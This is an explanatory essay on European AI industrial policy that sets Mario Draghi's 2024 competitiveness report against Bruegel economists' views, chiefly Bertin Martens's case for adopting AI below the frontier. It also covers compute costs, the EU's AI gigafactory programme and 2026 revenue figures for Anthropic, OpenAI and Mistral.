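# Bruegel on European AI industrial policy and the Draghi report

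## Draghi's case for public AI investment and Bruegel's 2024 memos

Bruegel is a Brussels think tank that works on economic policy, mainly that of the European Union (EU). Since 2024 its fellows have debated how the EU should respond to its lag in artificial intelligence (AI). Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, framed that debate in September 2024 with a report on European competitiveness, in which he called for public investment in computing and in European AI models. Two Bruegel economists, Bertin Martens and Mario Mariniello, think Europe has more to gain from using AI than from racing to build the most advanced systems, though they disagree about regulation.

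In *Unite, defend, grow*, the collection of policy memos they edited for Bruegel, Demertzis, Sapir and Zettelmeyer (2024) write that the opinions belong to each memo's authors and that Bruegel "does not have an institutional view". Views attributed to Bruegel are usually those of one or two economists. Many of the memo authors also hold posts elsewhere. Martens, for instance, is at Tilburg University, and Reinhilde Veugelers, who wrote on research policy, is at KU Leuven.

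Draghi also wrote his report, *The future of European competitiveness*, in his own name. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked him for it in September 2023, and the Commission's page for the report describes it as his "personal vision". The Commission has since drawn heavily on his analysis, including in its "competitiveness compass" of January 2025, a five-year roadmap for economic policy.

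### The gap that both sides want to explain

Europe produces less per hour of work than the United States, and the gap has widened since the 1990s. Draghi (2024), in *The future of European competitiveness*, puts EU labour productivity at 22% of the American level in 1945, 95% in 1995 and below 80% at the time of writing. Lower productivity explains about 70% of the price-adjusted gap in GDP per head.

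Draghi attributes the gap between US and EU productivity growth to digital technology. Between 2000 and 2019, productivity outside the main information and communications industries grew by 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data. He treats this difference as close to zero because the EU as a whole did somewhat better than those ten.

That calculation seems to call for more European tech companies. But Draghi adds that American finance and professional services also had fast productivity growth, which he attributes to how well firms there adopted digital tools, so the calculation may understate what technology contributes through use. People who stress Europe's missing tech sector will want it to build AI, while those who stress finance and professional services will want it to adopt AI. In Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), Martens accepts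 Draghi's diagnosis but objects to his remedy.

### Why Draghi expects private money to fall short

Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* contains most of the figures on AI. American developers have built 73% of the foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) created since 2017, and Chinese developers 15%. Venture capitalists put about $8 billion into AI in the EU in 2023, against $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China. Only 11% of EU companies used AI, while the EU's target for 2030 is 75%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the main "hyperscalers" (companies that run very large cloud data centres), held 65% of the European cloud market, and the largest European operator held 2%.

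Draghi's case for public investment in AI starts from the cost of the technology, not a shortage of savings. European households saved more than American ones in 2022, €1,390 billion against €840 billion. But AI requires heavy spending before it earns anything, and the cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, had grown two- or threefold every year for eight years. Draghi expected it to reach $1 billion soon and perhaps $10 billion by 2030. American hyperscalers can fund this themselves or through partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI, but Europe has no hyperscaler.

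The EU also lacks venture capital. Its funds raise 5% of the world's total, compared with 52% for American funds. Draghi doubts that the financial sector's caution fully explains the gap. National rules still divide the single market, so European start-ups have poorer growth prospects at home and seek less funding. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that were later valued at over $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the US. Europe's big spenders on research are still carmakers, as they were twenty years ago.

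All of this could be an argument for better capital markets and a more complete single market, and Draghi asks for both. He makes two further arguments for public money. The first is macroeconomic. In the Commission's model, the cost of capital would have to fall by about 2.5 percentage points for markets alone to raise private investment by around 4% of GDP, and Draghi thinks financial reform would lower it by substantially less. But this argument applies to his whole programme of €750 to €800 billion a year in extra investment, including energy and defence, and not to AI specifically.

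The other argument, in Part B, is specific to AI. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a "digital twin", an AI-run simulation of its factory, to test whether the factory could make a new product. Building the twin means replicating the factory, its robots and its processes, then layering an algorithm on top. An AI developer, a research institute and an industrial firm have to work together from an early stage, and if nobody brings them together, the twin is never built. Draghi calls this a market failure. This is the better of the two arguments for his purpose, although it supports coordination and shared data more than it supports large computers.

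Draghi fears that Europe will depend entirely on models designed abroad, first for general uses and then for specialised ones in cars, banking, telecoms and health. Europe still has strengths it could lose, such as in service robots, where it has almost half of the world's roughly 1,000 suppliers. But he does not ask the EU to match American laboratories in every area. He wants low trade barriers with the US so that Europe keeps access to the latest models and processors. He also wants industrial policy to support sectors rather than chosen companies, target a stated market failure, and avoid supporting what private firms would do anyway.

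### What Draghi proposed

Draghi groups his AI proposals under a new "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". The first concerns EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme of publicly owned supercomputers, set up in 2018. When he wrote, three of its machines, in Finland, Italy and Spain, ranked among the world's top ten, and he calls the network "a unique advantage to exploit". Its main users had been scientists. Draghi wants much more of its compute (the chips and data centres that AI models need) to go to training new models. He also wants to extend its use to fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further data) and inference (running a finished model to answer users). He would link public machines with private ones in a "federated" system so that developers could train a model across several sites.

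In January 2024 the Commission had already proposed "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers AI computing on or around a EuroHPC supercomputer. The EU changed EuroHPC's rules that year to open the supercomputers to commercial firms. Martens describes both steps in Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) and puts EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 at €7 billion. By 2026 the EU had selected 19 AI factories.

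To pay for the expansion, Draghi proposes that public computing centres give promising start-ups free computing time in return for equity options, royalties or dividends. The centres would spend the proceeds from successful start-ups on maintenance and new capacity, which they could then lend to other start-ups. Draghi calls this "computing capital". The scheme can sustain itself only if enough of the start-ups become valuable, and by Draghi's account their chances depend on finance and a market that Europe has yet to provide.

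Draghi next proposes "vertical" models, meaning models for a single industry, in ten fields: cars and mobility, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals, and healthcare. Companies in each field would freely contribute data to a common pool, since one manufacturer's records are seldom enough to train a good model. The EU would fund the models and protect participants from antitrust action, because rivals who exchange data can look like a cartel. Draghi also proposes certifying data brokers in advance as compliant with EU law and letting companies test applications in "sandboxes", where regulators watch experiments under relaxed rules.

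To coordinate the industry models, Draghi proposes a "CERN-like AI incubator", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would be spread across laboratories for each sector, where research institutes, AI firms and leading industrial companies would work together on early-stage research and define the problems worth solving. Prize contests would follow, open to teams from anywhere in the EU, with some teams dropping out at each stage and the rest receiving more money.

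Draghi writes that it is "too late" for the EU to develop systematic challengers to the big American cloud providers, and that trying would draw money away from fields with better prospects. He wants smaller European providers to consolidate, helped by common procurement rules and a "passport" that would stop member states from adding their own requirements. The goal is a European industry that can serve sensitive customers such as public administrations, with European firms controlling security and encryption even where the underlying technology is American. Martens describes the same proposal as consolidation "to create hyperscale computing infrastructure", which is much more than Draghi asks for.

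In the same policy brief, Martens also writes that Draghi proposed to allocate €100 billion for AI infrastructure, but neither the chapter on innovation in Part A nor the one on computing and AI in Part B contains such a proposal. The report does mention sums of about that size for other things. Companies and governments had announced around €100 billion of investment in European chip production. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a budget of close to €100 billion, and Draghi proposed doubling this to €200 billion over seven years for its successor, on condition of reform. Martens's number may come from that increase, but the money would pay for research in every field.

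The correction matters for the later dispute about cost because Draghi gives no cost for his AI programme in those chapters. A critic has to estimate the cost of upgrading EuroHPC, and a defender can reply that Draghi meant something smaller. The large public figures for AI investment came from the Commission in February 2025, when it launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion.

### Martens's memo on digital affairs

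Bruegel published *Unite, defend, grow* on 4 September 2024, five days before Draghi's report came out, so neither Martens nor Veugelers was responding to Draghi. Bruegel has produced a volume of memos like this after every European election since 2009, and most of the memos address an incoming commissioner.

Martens's memo, in the volume that Demertzis and colleagues edited, shares Draghi's aim of narrowing the productivity gap through digital innovation. But he writes that public funds "alone cannot bridge the digital investment gap with the US", and he wants the EU to develop private equity and venture capital as well. He argues that the money should build European networks to rival the American platforms. Those platforms are strong because each links many services and becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. If regulators weaken them while Europe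 has nothing to replace them, European users end up worse off.

Two of Martens's proposals are for public infrastructure on a European scale, so he does not oppose public initiative. A digital euro could become the EU's first single payments platform, and an EU-wide identity platform could give people one secure, neutral way to log in to many services. His model is the growth of today's large technology companies, which drew a mass of users to one application and then offered them others. A common European platform could do the same without giving a single firm control. Unlike Draghi's supercomputers, these platforms would start from the demand side, bringing in users first and leaving companies to find services to sell them. The argument depends on large numbers of Europeans adopting a public log-in, which is uncertain.

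Draghi and Martens hold similar views on data. Martens also wants industrial data pools, and he offers the rules of the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records, as a blueprint. He recommends techniques such as federated machine learning, which trains a model on data where they are stored, so that owners need not hand over their records. The two disagree about how to get companies to take part. Draghi relies on firms to contribute voluntarily once they are protected from antitrust action. Martens expects the market to fail because data are often worth more to society than to the company that holds them, and he foresees further regulation to close that gap. In his reaction to Draghi, he noted that voluntary contributions had not been very successful so far.

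The rest of the memo deals with regulation. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, had only just become law, and the Commission's new AI Office still had to write dozens of guidelines and implementing acts. Martens saw the guidelines as a chance to keep the costs of compliance and market entry low and to settle how responsibility is divided among those who develop, deploy and use a model.

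He goes further on copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data, and Martens suggests revising that clause, or at least applying it in a way that favours innovation. Copyright exists to reward people for creating things, but generative AI has made creative content much cheaper to produce, with benefits well beyond the media industry. He argues that this has shifted the balance between the creator's exclusive right and everyone else's gain. Wide access to training data would also keep the market for models competitive. Writers whose books are used for training could reasonably object that Martens argues from principle, without measuring either side of that balance.

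### Veugelers's memo and the European ARPA

Veugelers, writing to the research commissioner in the same volume, separates the gap into business and government spending. In 2022 European businesses spent 1.22% of GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% for American businesses, while European governments spent 0.66%, compared with 0.6% for the American government. On these numbers, the whole shortfall is in business spending, and a general increase in public research budgets would add to the one component in which Europe already leads slightly. Draghi similarly finds that EU companies spent about half as much on research and development as American ones relative to GDP in 2021, a difference of some €270 billion, which he attributes to the size of the American tech sector and how heavily it invests in research.

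If governments already spend enough, the question becomes how they spend the money. Veugelers proposes an independent EU research agency modelled on the American ARPA agencies. The oldest, DARPA, funds high-risk research for the US defence department, and others cover fields such as energy and health. An ARPA hires programme managers from universities and industry for a few years at a time. Each manager picks a hard technical problem, pays several teams to attack it in different ways, ends the projects that stall and moves their money to those that advance. An ordinary research council instead invites proposals and has committees of scientists rank them. Most of an ARPA's projects can fail, provided that a few open up a technology in which companies then invest.

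Draghi wants much the same thing and shows how far Europe is from having it. The nearest EU equivalent, the European Innovation Council's Pathfinder scheme, had €256 million for 2024, compared with $4.1 billion for DARPA and $2 billion for the other ARPA agencies. EU officials, rather than leading scientists, mostly run the European scheme, and Draghi would turn the council into a "genuine 'ARPA-type agency'". The independence Veugelers asks for matters here because a manager who must satisfy 27 governments will find it hard to cancel a project in any of them. Even a full-sized European ARPA would spend only a few billion a year against a business shortfall in the hundreds of billions, so its value depends on how much private research it prompts. A year after his report, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) welcomed the Commission's plan to raise Horizon Europe to €175 billion but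 had a reservation about breakthrough research.

### First reactions inside Bruegel

Bruegel's economists divided over Draghi's report within days, largely by subject. According to Bruegel's *Is Mario Draghi's EU competitiveness report the landmark plan that was promised?* (2024), Simone Tagliapietra fully endorsed its approach to climate and industry, and Fiona Scott Morton applauded it on competition policy but noted some inconsistencies. Georg Zachmann questioned the help for energy-intensive firms, and Martens thought Draghi had identified the right digital weaknesses but failed to address them. The newsletter's author liked the proposals on innovation, capital markets and common debt, but feared the subsidies and trade measures could backfire.

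## Martens's alternative: applications below the frontier

Two days after Draghi's report came out, Martens replied with *Draghi disappoints on digital*, a short commentary for Bruegel. He agrees with Draghi about why Europe fell behind but objects that Draghi treats digital technology as a sector, worth 5.5% of EU GDP, when every industry uses it. That narrow view makes networks, chips and data centres the obvious things to fund, although Draghi's own evidence suggests that services bought over the networks matter far more to growth.

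This is a little unfair, because Draghi credits American banks and professional firms with adopting digital tools well, and his ten industry models are applications, not hardware. Martens's criticism is stronger on cloud computing. Draghi blames Europe's weakness there partly on expensive electricity and property, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google pay the same prices when they build data centres in Europe. As Draghi eventually concedes, European providers mostly lack the software and business services that the Americans sell on top of storage and processing. Merging several small providers would not give them that software or those services.

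Martens would rather see European firms copy Snowflake and Palantir, American companies that sell data services that run on other companies' clouds. He says this needs no public money. Palantir is an odd example, since the CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor and American government agencies were among its first customers.

### What an AI firm needs besides chips

In his October 2024 policy brief for Bruegel, *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, Martens turns the complaint into an economic argument. A European start-up that trains a large general model on a EuroHPC supercomputer has a fixed training cost, the same for ten customers as for ten million. To recover that cost, it needs what Martens calls complementary markets: many customers, cloud services on which to run the model for them, and investors who will cover its losses in the meantime.

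The big American companies already have the customers. Microsoft can put a model into its office software, Meta can use one to target advertising, and Google can add one to search. A start-up has to build a product and find buyers from scratch, which Martens considers very hard. His example is OpenAI, which had a successful product in 2024 but still could not cover its costs. Capital is scarce too. The EU received only 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024.

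Subsidised computing provides none of this. After training, the start-up must answer users' queries every day, preferably on chips designed for inference. Martens found nothing in the amended EuroHPC rules that guarantees it the daily computing access this requires, or extra capacity if it grows quickly. The rules also do not specify how the authorities will set prices or divide machine time between companies and scientists. If they charge less than the market rate, a public machine will compete unfairly with the private cloud firms that Europe wants to encourage. Martens accepts that public funds might replace some private equity, but they cannot supply a large number of paying customers.

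So the start-up turns to an American company. Martens draws on the economist David Teece to explain why a simple contract is often not enough. A firm gains by reusing something it already has, such as a customer base, for a new product. In principle a start-up could rent access to those customers, but in digital services neither side can easily measure what the other contributes. They therefore struggle to agree on a price, and a merger or close partnership is often easier. Martens thinks European AI researchers and patent holders also move to the US because it has what they are missing. If he is right, Europe could pay to train a model and then watch its developer leave.

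Martens called these partnerships "co-opetition" in a December 2024 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *The Incongruent Economics of AI*. One example is Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Such deals let new developers enter the market but also strengthen the large companies they partner with. Martens accepted this trade-off because he thought the EU could not afford to reach the frontier with taxpayers' money.

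### Why he would leave derived models to the market

Martens's alternative relies on derived models, meaning smaller or specialised models and applications built on an existing large one. A manufacturer might connect an existing model to its maintenance records so that engineers can ask why a machine keeps failing. The manufacturer pays to adapt and run the model, but someone else has already paid to train it. Martens calls this prospering "below the frontier". Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so he expects most of the productivity growth to come from the spread of existing models rather than the newest ones.

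Economists usually justify a subsidy by arguing that private firms would otherwise supply too little of something. Martens sees no sign of that here. According to the count he cites, developers were releasing more than a dozen derived models an hour in 2024, and OpenAI's store held millions of special-purpose versions of ChatGPT.

Those numbers show that entering the market is cheap. They are much weaker evidence that a maker of car parts can get the model it needs, since many of the ChatGPT versions are just the standard model with some instructions and documents attached. Martens and Draghi are closer on industrial AI than their general positions suggest. Draghi saw a market failure in coordination and data, and Martens partly agrees. In his reply to Draghi, he wrote that policymakers might need to ease access to companies' datasets, though he saw no need to finance the models themselves.

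Martens's own programme consists mostly of removing obstacles. Competition authorities would allow partnerships and even mergers between start-ups and big tech companies, unless the contracts shut out rivals. Policymakers would try to deepen Europe's private equity and venture capital markets, which Draghi also wants, and apply the AI Act in a way that favours innovation. Because specialised models don't need enormous data centres or funding rounds, Martens expects smaller venture funds and medium-sized European cloud providers to develop around them.

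In *How should the EU position itself in the AI technology race?* (2024), a Bruegel newsletter from the same month, Martens adds that this would give the EU time to repair its complementary markets, but he doesn't say how much. It is also unclear whether funds and cloud firms that grow by serving small models could ever support a large one, or whether Europe would stay below the frontier.

### What DeepSeek changed

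In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Share prices fell sharply because investors doubted that AI still needed so much expensive hardware. If they were right, Martens's case against European frontier models would be much weaker. He responded that March in Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), arguing that R1 continued an existing trend.

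Martens was most interested in distillation. A developer asks a large "teacher" model many questions, records its answers and reasoning steps, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, so it needs less data and computing. According to Martens, DeepSeek produced 800,000 examples using its own earlier model, V3, as well as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and probably OpenAI's o1. Other researchers soon got good results by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples.

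DeepSeek's low price covered only this last stage, not the cost of V3 and the other teacher models. Student models still need teachers, and Martens cites research in which a student learned less well from a teacher that was too far ahead of it.

Martens thought the lasting change was in who pays and when. Developers had been spending heavily on training before they sold anything. With reasoning models, more of the cost comes at inference, because working through a problem at length takes more computing per answer. Small models are cheaper to run, but he expected lower prices to increase use so much that total demand for computing would still rise.

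Cheaper models also reduce profits. Suppose training costs *F*, each answer costs *c* to compute, and the developer sells *q* answers. To break even, it must charge *c* + *F*/*q* per answer. When several models are about equally good, developers undercut each other to win customers, so the price falls towards *c*, the marginal cost, and nobody recovers *F*. Distillation makes this worse because a rival can copy part of what the developer spent *F* to create. A developer can avoid this by offering something distinctive enough to charge more for, or by bundling the model with another product in which it has a stronger position, as Microsoft does with office software. A start-up without such a product has to rely on being distinctive.

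Martens concludes that computing capacity for inference is worth building in Europe, because demand will grow and the machines work best near their users. He still considers large European foundation models risky, because their developers would face falling prices without an established business to support them.

Martens recognises that derived models depend on somebody continuing to train large ones. If prices fall to marginal cost, only companies that can bundle will keep training them, and European firms will depend on a few American platforms for their teacher models. If prices stay well above marginal cost, the supply of teacher models is safer, but building a frontier model is a better business than he suggests. He leaves open how far governments should protect developers from copying, but leans towards less protection than before because he thinks AI has made innovation cheaper.

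### The revenue test

Both papers assume that a developer without an established platform will struggle to earn back its training costs. Martens went further in the December 2024 talk, saying that OpenAI could not sustain itself even if it kept all the revenue from ChatGPT and its app store. Three months later he compared its 2024 revenue of $5 billion with Microsoft's $245 billion. The accounts for 2026 allow a better test of the assumption.

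Anthropic is the hardest case for Martens. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it owns no search engine, office suite or social network. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on computing rented at short notice and taking a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

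Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on operations over nine months, on revenue of $33 billion, counting the half-year results from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its reported net losses were many times larger, but most of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which has little to do with the cost of building models.

American accounting rules treat research as a current expense, so the operating figures should include most of the cost of training. A company selling at marginal cost would have made a loss equal to its spending on training, research and sales. Anthropic came close to breaking even, so it must charge well above *c*. It also does not depend on bundling. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from customers paying for the text its models process, with a smaller share from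 subscriptions. Prices are under some pressure. Cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models more.

Martens was right about how start-ups reach their customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has committed to buying about $121 billion of services from Google's cloud. So a developer can do without its own platform, but Anthropic's growth owes much to the partnerships Martens wants regulators to allow. Its willingness to pay extra for machines at short notice also fits his forecast that demand for computing would keep rising.

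Anthropic hasn't yet earned enough to cover its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Investors are betting that growth will continue. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

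OpenAI fits Martens's account better. According to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, ten times the 2024 figure, but had barely moved in two months. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash during the year. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, so it was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, even with over 100 million paying ChatGPT users.

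The weak reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model was one reason for the stall. This fits the competition Martens described, in which customers have good alternatives and a developer must keep producing better models to keep growing. OpenAI has also turned to advertising, the business that supports Google and Meta, but ads bring in only about 6% of its revenue. These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's because OpenAI is still private, most of the numbers come from leaks, and the company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue.

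Investors nonetheless valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest fundraising, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Neither American company had a platform when it started, and both found customers and capital on a scale that Martens's 2024 papers give little reason to expect. But they did so in the US, with American cloud companies as partners. Of these three developers, only Mistral, which is in France, can be used to test his claim about Europe.

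Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. South Korea's Samsung led the round, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up with private investors. European risk capital is evidently less scarce than it was in 2024, and public money has helped, as Martens acknowledged it might. Even so, the round would cover about four weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn.

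The revenue gap is even wider. In April, Mistral forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). Anthropic averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter.

Mistral has also moved towards the kind of business Martens recommends. It sells tools that companies use to build their own specialised models, and an assistant they can run on their own premises. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) describes Mistral's expansion from models into software and computing infrastructure, which raises its costs and brings it more competitors. But Mistral still trains general models, and will spend part of its new funding on training more.

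Martens said in the 2024 talk that Mistral was moving to the US. Two years later it is still a French company, with more than 125 large customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It wins them partly by promising control over their data and independence from any single supplier. Martens gives this source of demand little weight in his account of missing markets. Mistral gave no figures for profit or current revenue when it announced its funding round, so it is unclear whether revenue from this demand can cover the cost of training its models.

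## What frontier computing costs and what the gigafactories can buy

Martens also argued that the EU could not afford frontier computing. In his October 2024 policy brief for Bruegel, he wrote that Meta's most advanced data centre reportedly held 600,000 Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's seven-year budget. EuroHPC had nine supercomputers, and Martens expected AI chips to be obsolete within a year. Bringing all nine up to Meta's level and keeping them there would therefore cost $162 billion a year.

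### Rebuilding the $162 billion estimate

The figure of 600,000 chips was a forecast for Meta's computing power across the whole company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year and that, counting its other chips, it would have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s. Martens cites a Reuters report from two weeks later and assigns the total to a single site.

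Multiplying by nine, which was just the number of EuroHPC machines, makes the error much larger. Nine copies of Meta's fleet would total 5.4 million chips, and neither Draghi nor the Commission had proposed anything on that scale.

The yearly replacement is based on a depreciation rate that Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, takes from a study of training costs by Ben Cottier and colleagues. He gives the rate as 140% a year, so a chip would be worth nothing after eight and a half months. He explains that the rate reflects how quickly new processors deliver more computing per dollar, but the same paper gives 2.1 to 2.5 years as the time it takes for the cost of a computation to halve. If a new chip can do the same work for half the money after 2.1 years, the old one should still be worth about half its price by then, so it would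 lose roughly 28% in the first year. The 140% is probably a misreading of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), which also works out at 28%.

With these corrections, one Meta-sized fleet costs $18 billion to buy and loses about $5 billion of its value in the first year. That loss is 3% of Martens's $162 billion estimate. It excludes servers, networks, buildings, electricity and staff, but even if they tripled the cost, Europe would pay less than a tenth of his estimate.

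Martens has a better argument in the working paper. Europe could afford to reach the frontier of 2024 but would struggle to stay there, because the cost of training a frontier model had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a buyer who only replaces old chips soon falls behind. If fleets had to grow as fast, an $18 billion fleet would become a $45 billion one after one year and a $281 billion one after three.

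### The break-even calculation

Martens extends this growth trend to 2030. Training a single model would then cost $60 billion, and the machines behind it would cost roughly ten times as much, $500 billion. With five competing companies, AI investment would reach $2.5 trillion. That is 7% of world investment and about 1.7% of world GDP, though Martens calls it 7% of world GDP. By 2035 the same trend would take AI investment well above world GDP, so it has to break at some point.

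Spending on frontier computing does not appear to have fallen below Martens's projection by 2026. On his curve, one developer's machines would cost about $12 billion that year, while Anthropic's long-term spending commitments average about $45 billion a year. The comparison is loose because those commitments include computing for customers' queries as well as training.

Martens then works out how large an economy would have to be to pay for all this. He assumes that digital companies make up 10% of GDP and invest $1 trillion in AI, which raises productivity by 3% in the other 90%. GDP therefore rises by 2.7%. If *I* is the investment, *g* the gain as a share of GDP and *s* the share of the gain that AI companies keep, they break even when GDP equals *I*/(*g* × *s*). That is $37 trillion if they keep the whole gain and $74 trillion if they keep half, though Martens prints $72 trillion for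 the second figure. He notes that the advanced economies together produce $75 trillion, and calls $1 trillion of investment "a credible choke-point". The EU's economy is about a quarter of the size required if AI companies keep half the gain.

The result depends heavily on how long the gain lasts, because Martens sets the whole investment against one year's gain. If the same spending kept GDP 2.7% higher for four years, an economy of $18.5 trillion, about the size of the EU's, would be large enough to recover the investment. The depreciation rate matters here too, since a company that must replace everything within a year has only that year to earn the money back.

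Other assumptions in the example also favor AI companies. Martens notes that productivity already grows by about 1.5% a year. If his 3% includes that growth, AI adds only the other half, and the required GDP doubles to $148 trillion, more than the world produces. It is also optimistic to assume that companies competing on price would keep half the gain. If they kept a tenth of the full 3%, they would need an economy of $370 trillion.

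The working paper's main estimate is that advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3% a year to sustain the cost trend to 2030. The extra 1.5 percentage points a year would add up to about 16% over a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.5% in that time, while economists at Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10%. Martens's summary gives these as yearly rates, but the body of the paper treats Acemoglu's figure as a total for the decade. Both forecasts date from 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now, so they are weak evidence that 3% is out of reach.

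Martens's calculation covers the whole frontier AI race, and it is less useful to a government than to an investor because a government can count the gains to everyone who uses AI, whoever keeps the profit. An investment of €30 billion is less than 0.2% of the EU's annual GDP, so even a small rise in productivity would repay it. But the public money would buy very little if companies would have made the same gains using American data centres.

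### From InvestAI to the July 2026 call

Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025 and set aside €20 billion of it for "AI gigafactories", EU-backed data centres that would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. Accounts differ on whether the €20 billion was public money, but the European Commission describes it as a sum to "be mobilised" from private investors, the EU, the European Investment Bank and national budgets, so it was the combined total. The plan has since grown to about €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public and more than €20 billion private. The €20 billion in recent reports is the private share.

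In January 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave the gigafactories a legal basis by adopting Regulation 2026/150, which added them to EuroHPC's mandate. The regulation allowed public authorities to help buy the equipment or promise to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical commentary on the plan, explains that the EU chose to buy computing time. A private consortium raises the money and builds the site. Once the site is running, the EU and national governments pay for a share of its computing over five years.

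The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs EuroHPC, sets out the detailed terms in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its contribution. The EU can therefore spend its full €5 billion only if consortia buy about €29 billion of equipment, which is close to the advertised total. The consortia must also pay for buildings and running costs.

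| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Possible EU money for expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Electrical load of the equipment at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

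An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power. EuroHPC JU scores each type of chip on its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth and divides by the H100's score, so 50,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100 would meet the minimum for a large site. At opening, a medium site needs only about as much computing power as JUPITER in Germany, which has around 24,000 H100 equivalents and is the most powerful of Europe's existing AI factories.

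Expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is available now, which matching national funds would bring to €2 billion over five years. If an hour on one H100 equivalent costs €2, a round figure for illustration, that would buy the public about 23,000 H100 equivalents running day and night for the five years. This is roughly the capacity of JUPITER and a tenth of what the seven sites must have at opening. If all €10 billion arrived and also covered five years of use, it would pay for about 114,000.

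This public share would not guarantee anyone a frontier training run. If public authorities want to train a very large model, the consortium only has to try, on a "best-efforts basis", to give them a single undivided block of computing. In the opening phase, half of the computing time bought from medium sites and 40% of that bought from large ones is for smaller uses, namely ready-made AI services that public administrations and small companies can use without AI specialists.

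### Progress since Draghi's report

Companies showed much early interest, but their proposals were not binding. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* records 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries by June 2025, while the Commission counts 77. According to a Commission statement quoted by BeBeez, the respondents expected to buy at least three million chips in total.

*EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026) reports that 18 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the time the formal call opened on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU later extended the deadline, closing the competition for large sites on 3 December 2026 but giving bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 because some governments still had to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Under the original timetable, EuroHPC JU would choose the winners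 in early 2027 and the sites would open within 18 months, so the first site is unlikely to open before mid-2028.

Several groups had prepared bids. In notes on the candidates, Lockwood describes a Nokia-led consortium from Finland, Estonia and Latvia that wants to build next to an existing EuroHPC machine in Kajaani, and a Bavarian consortium led by the state government, with no industrial partner. France's AION consortium aims for 288,000 H100 equivalents, almost three times the minimum for a large site.

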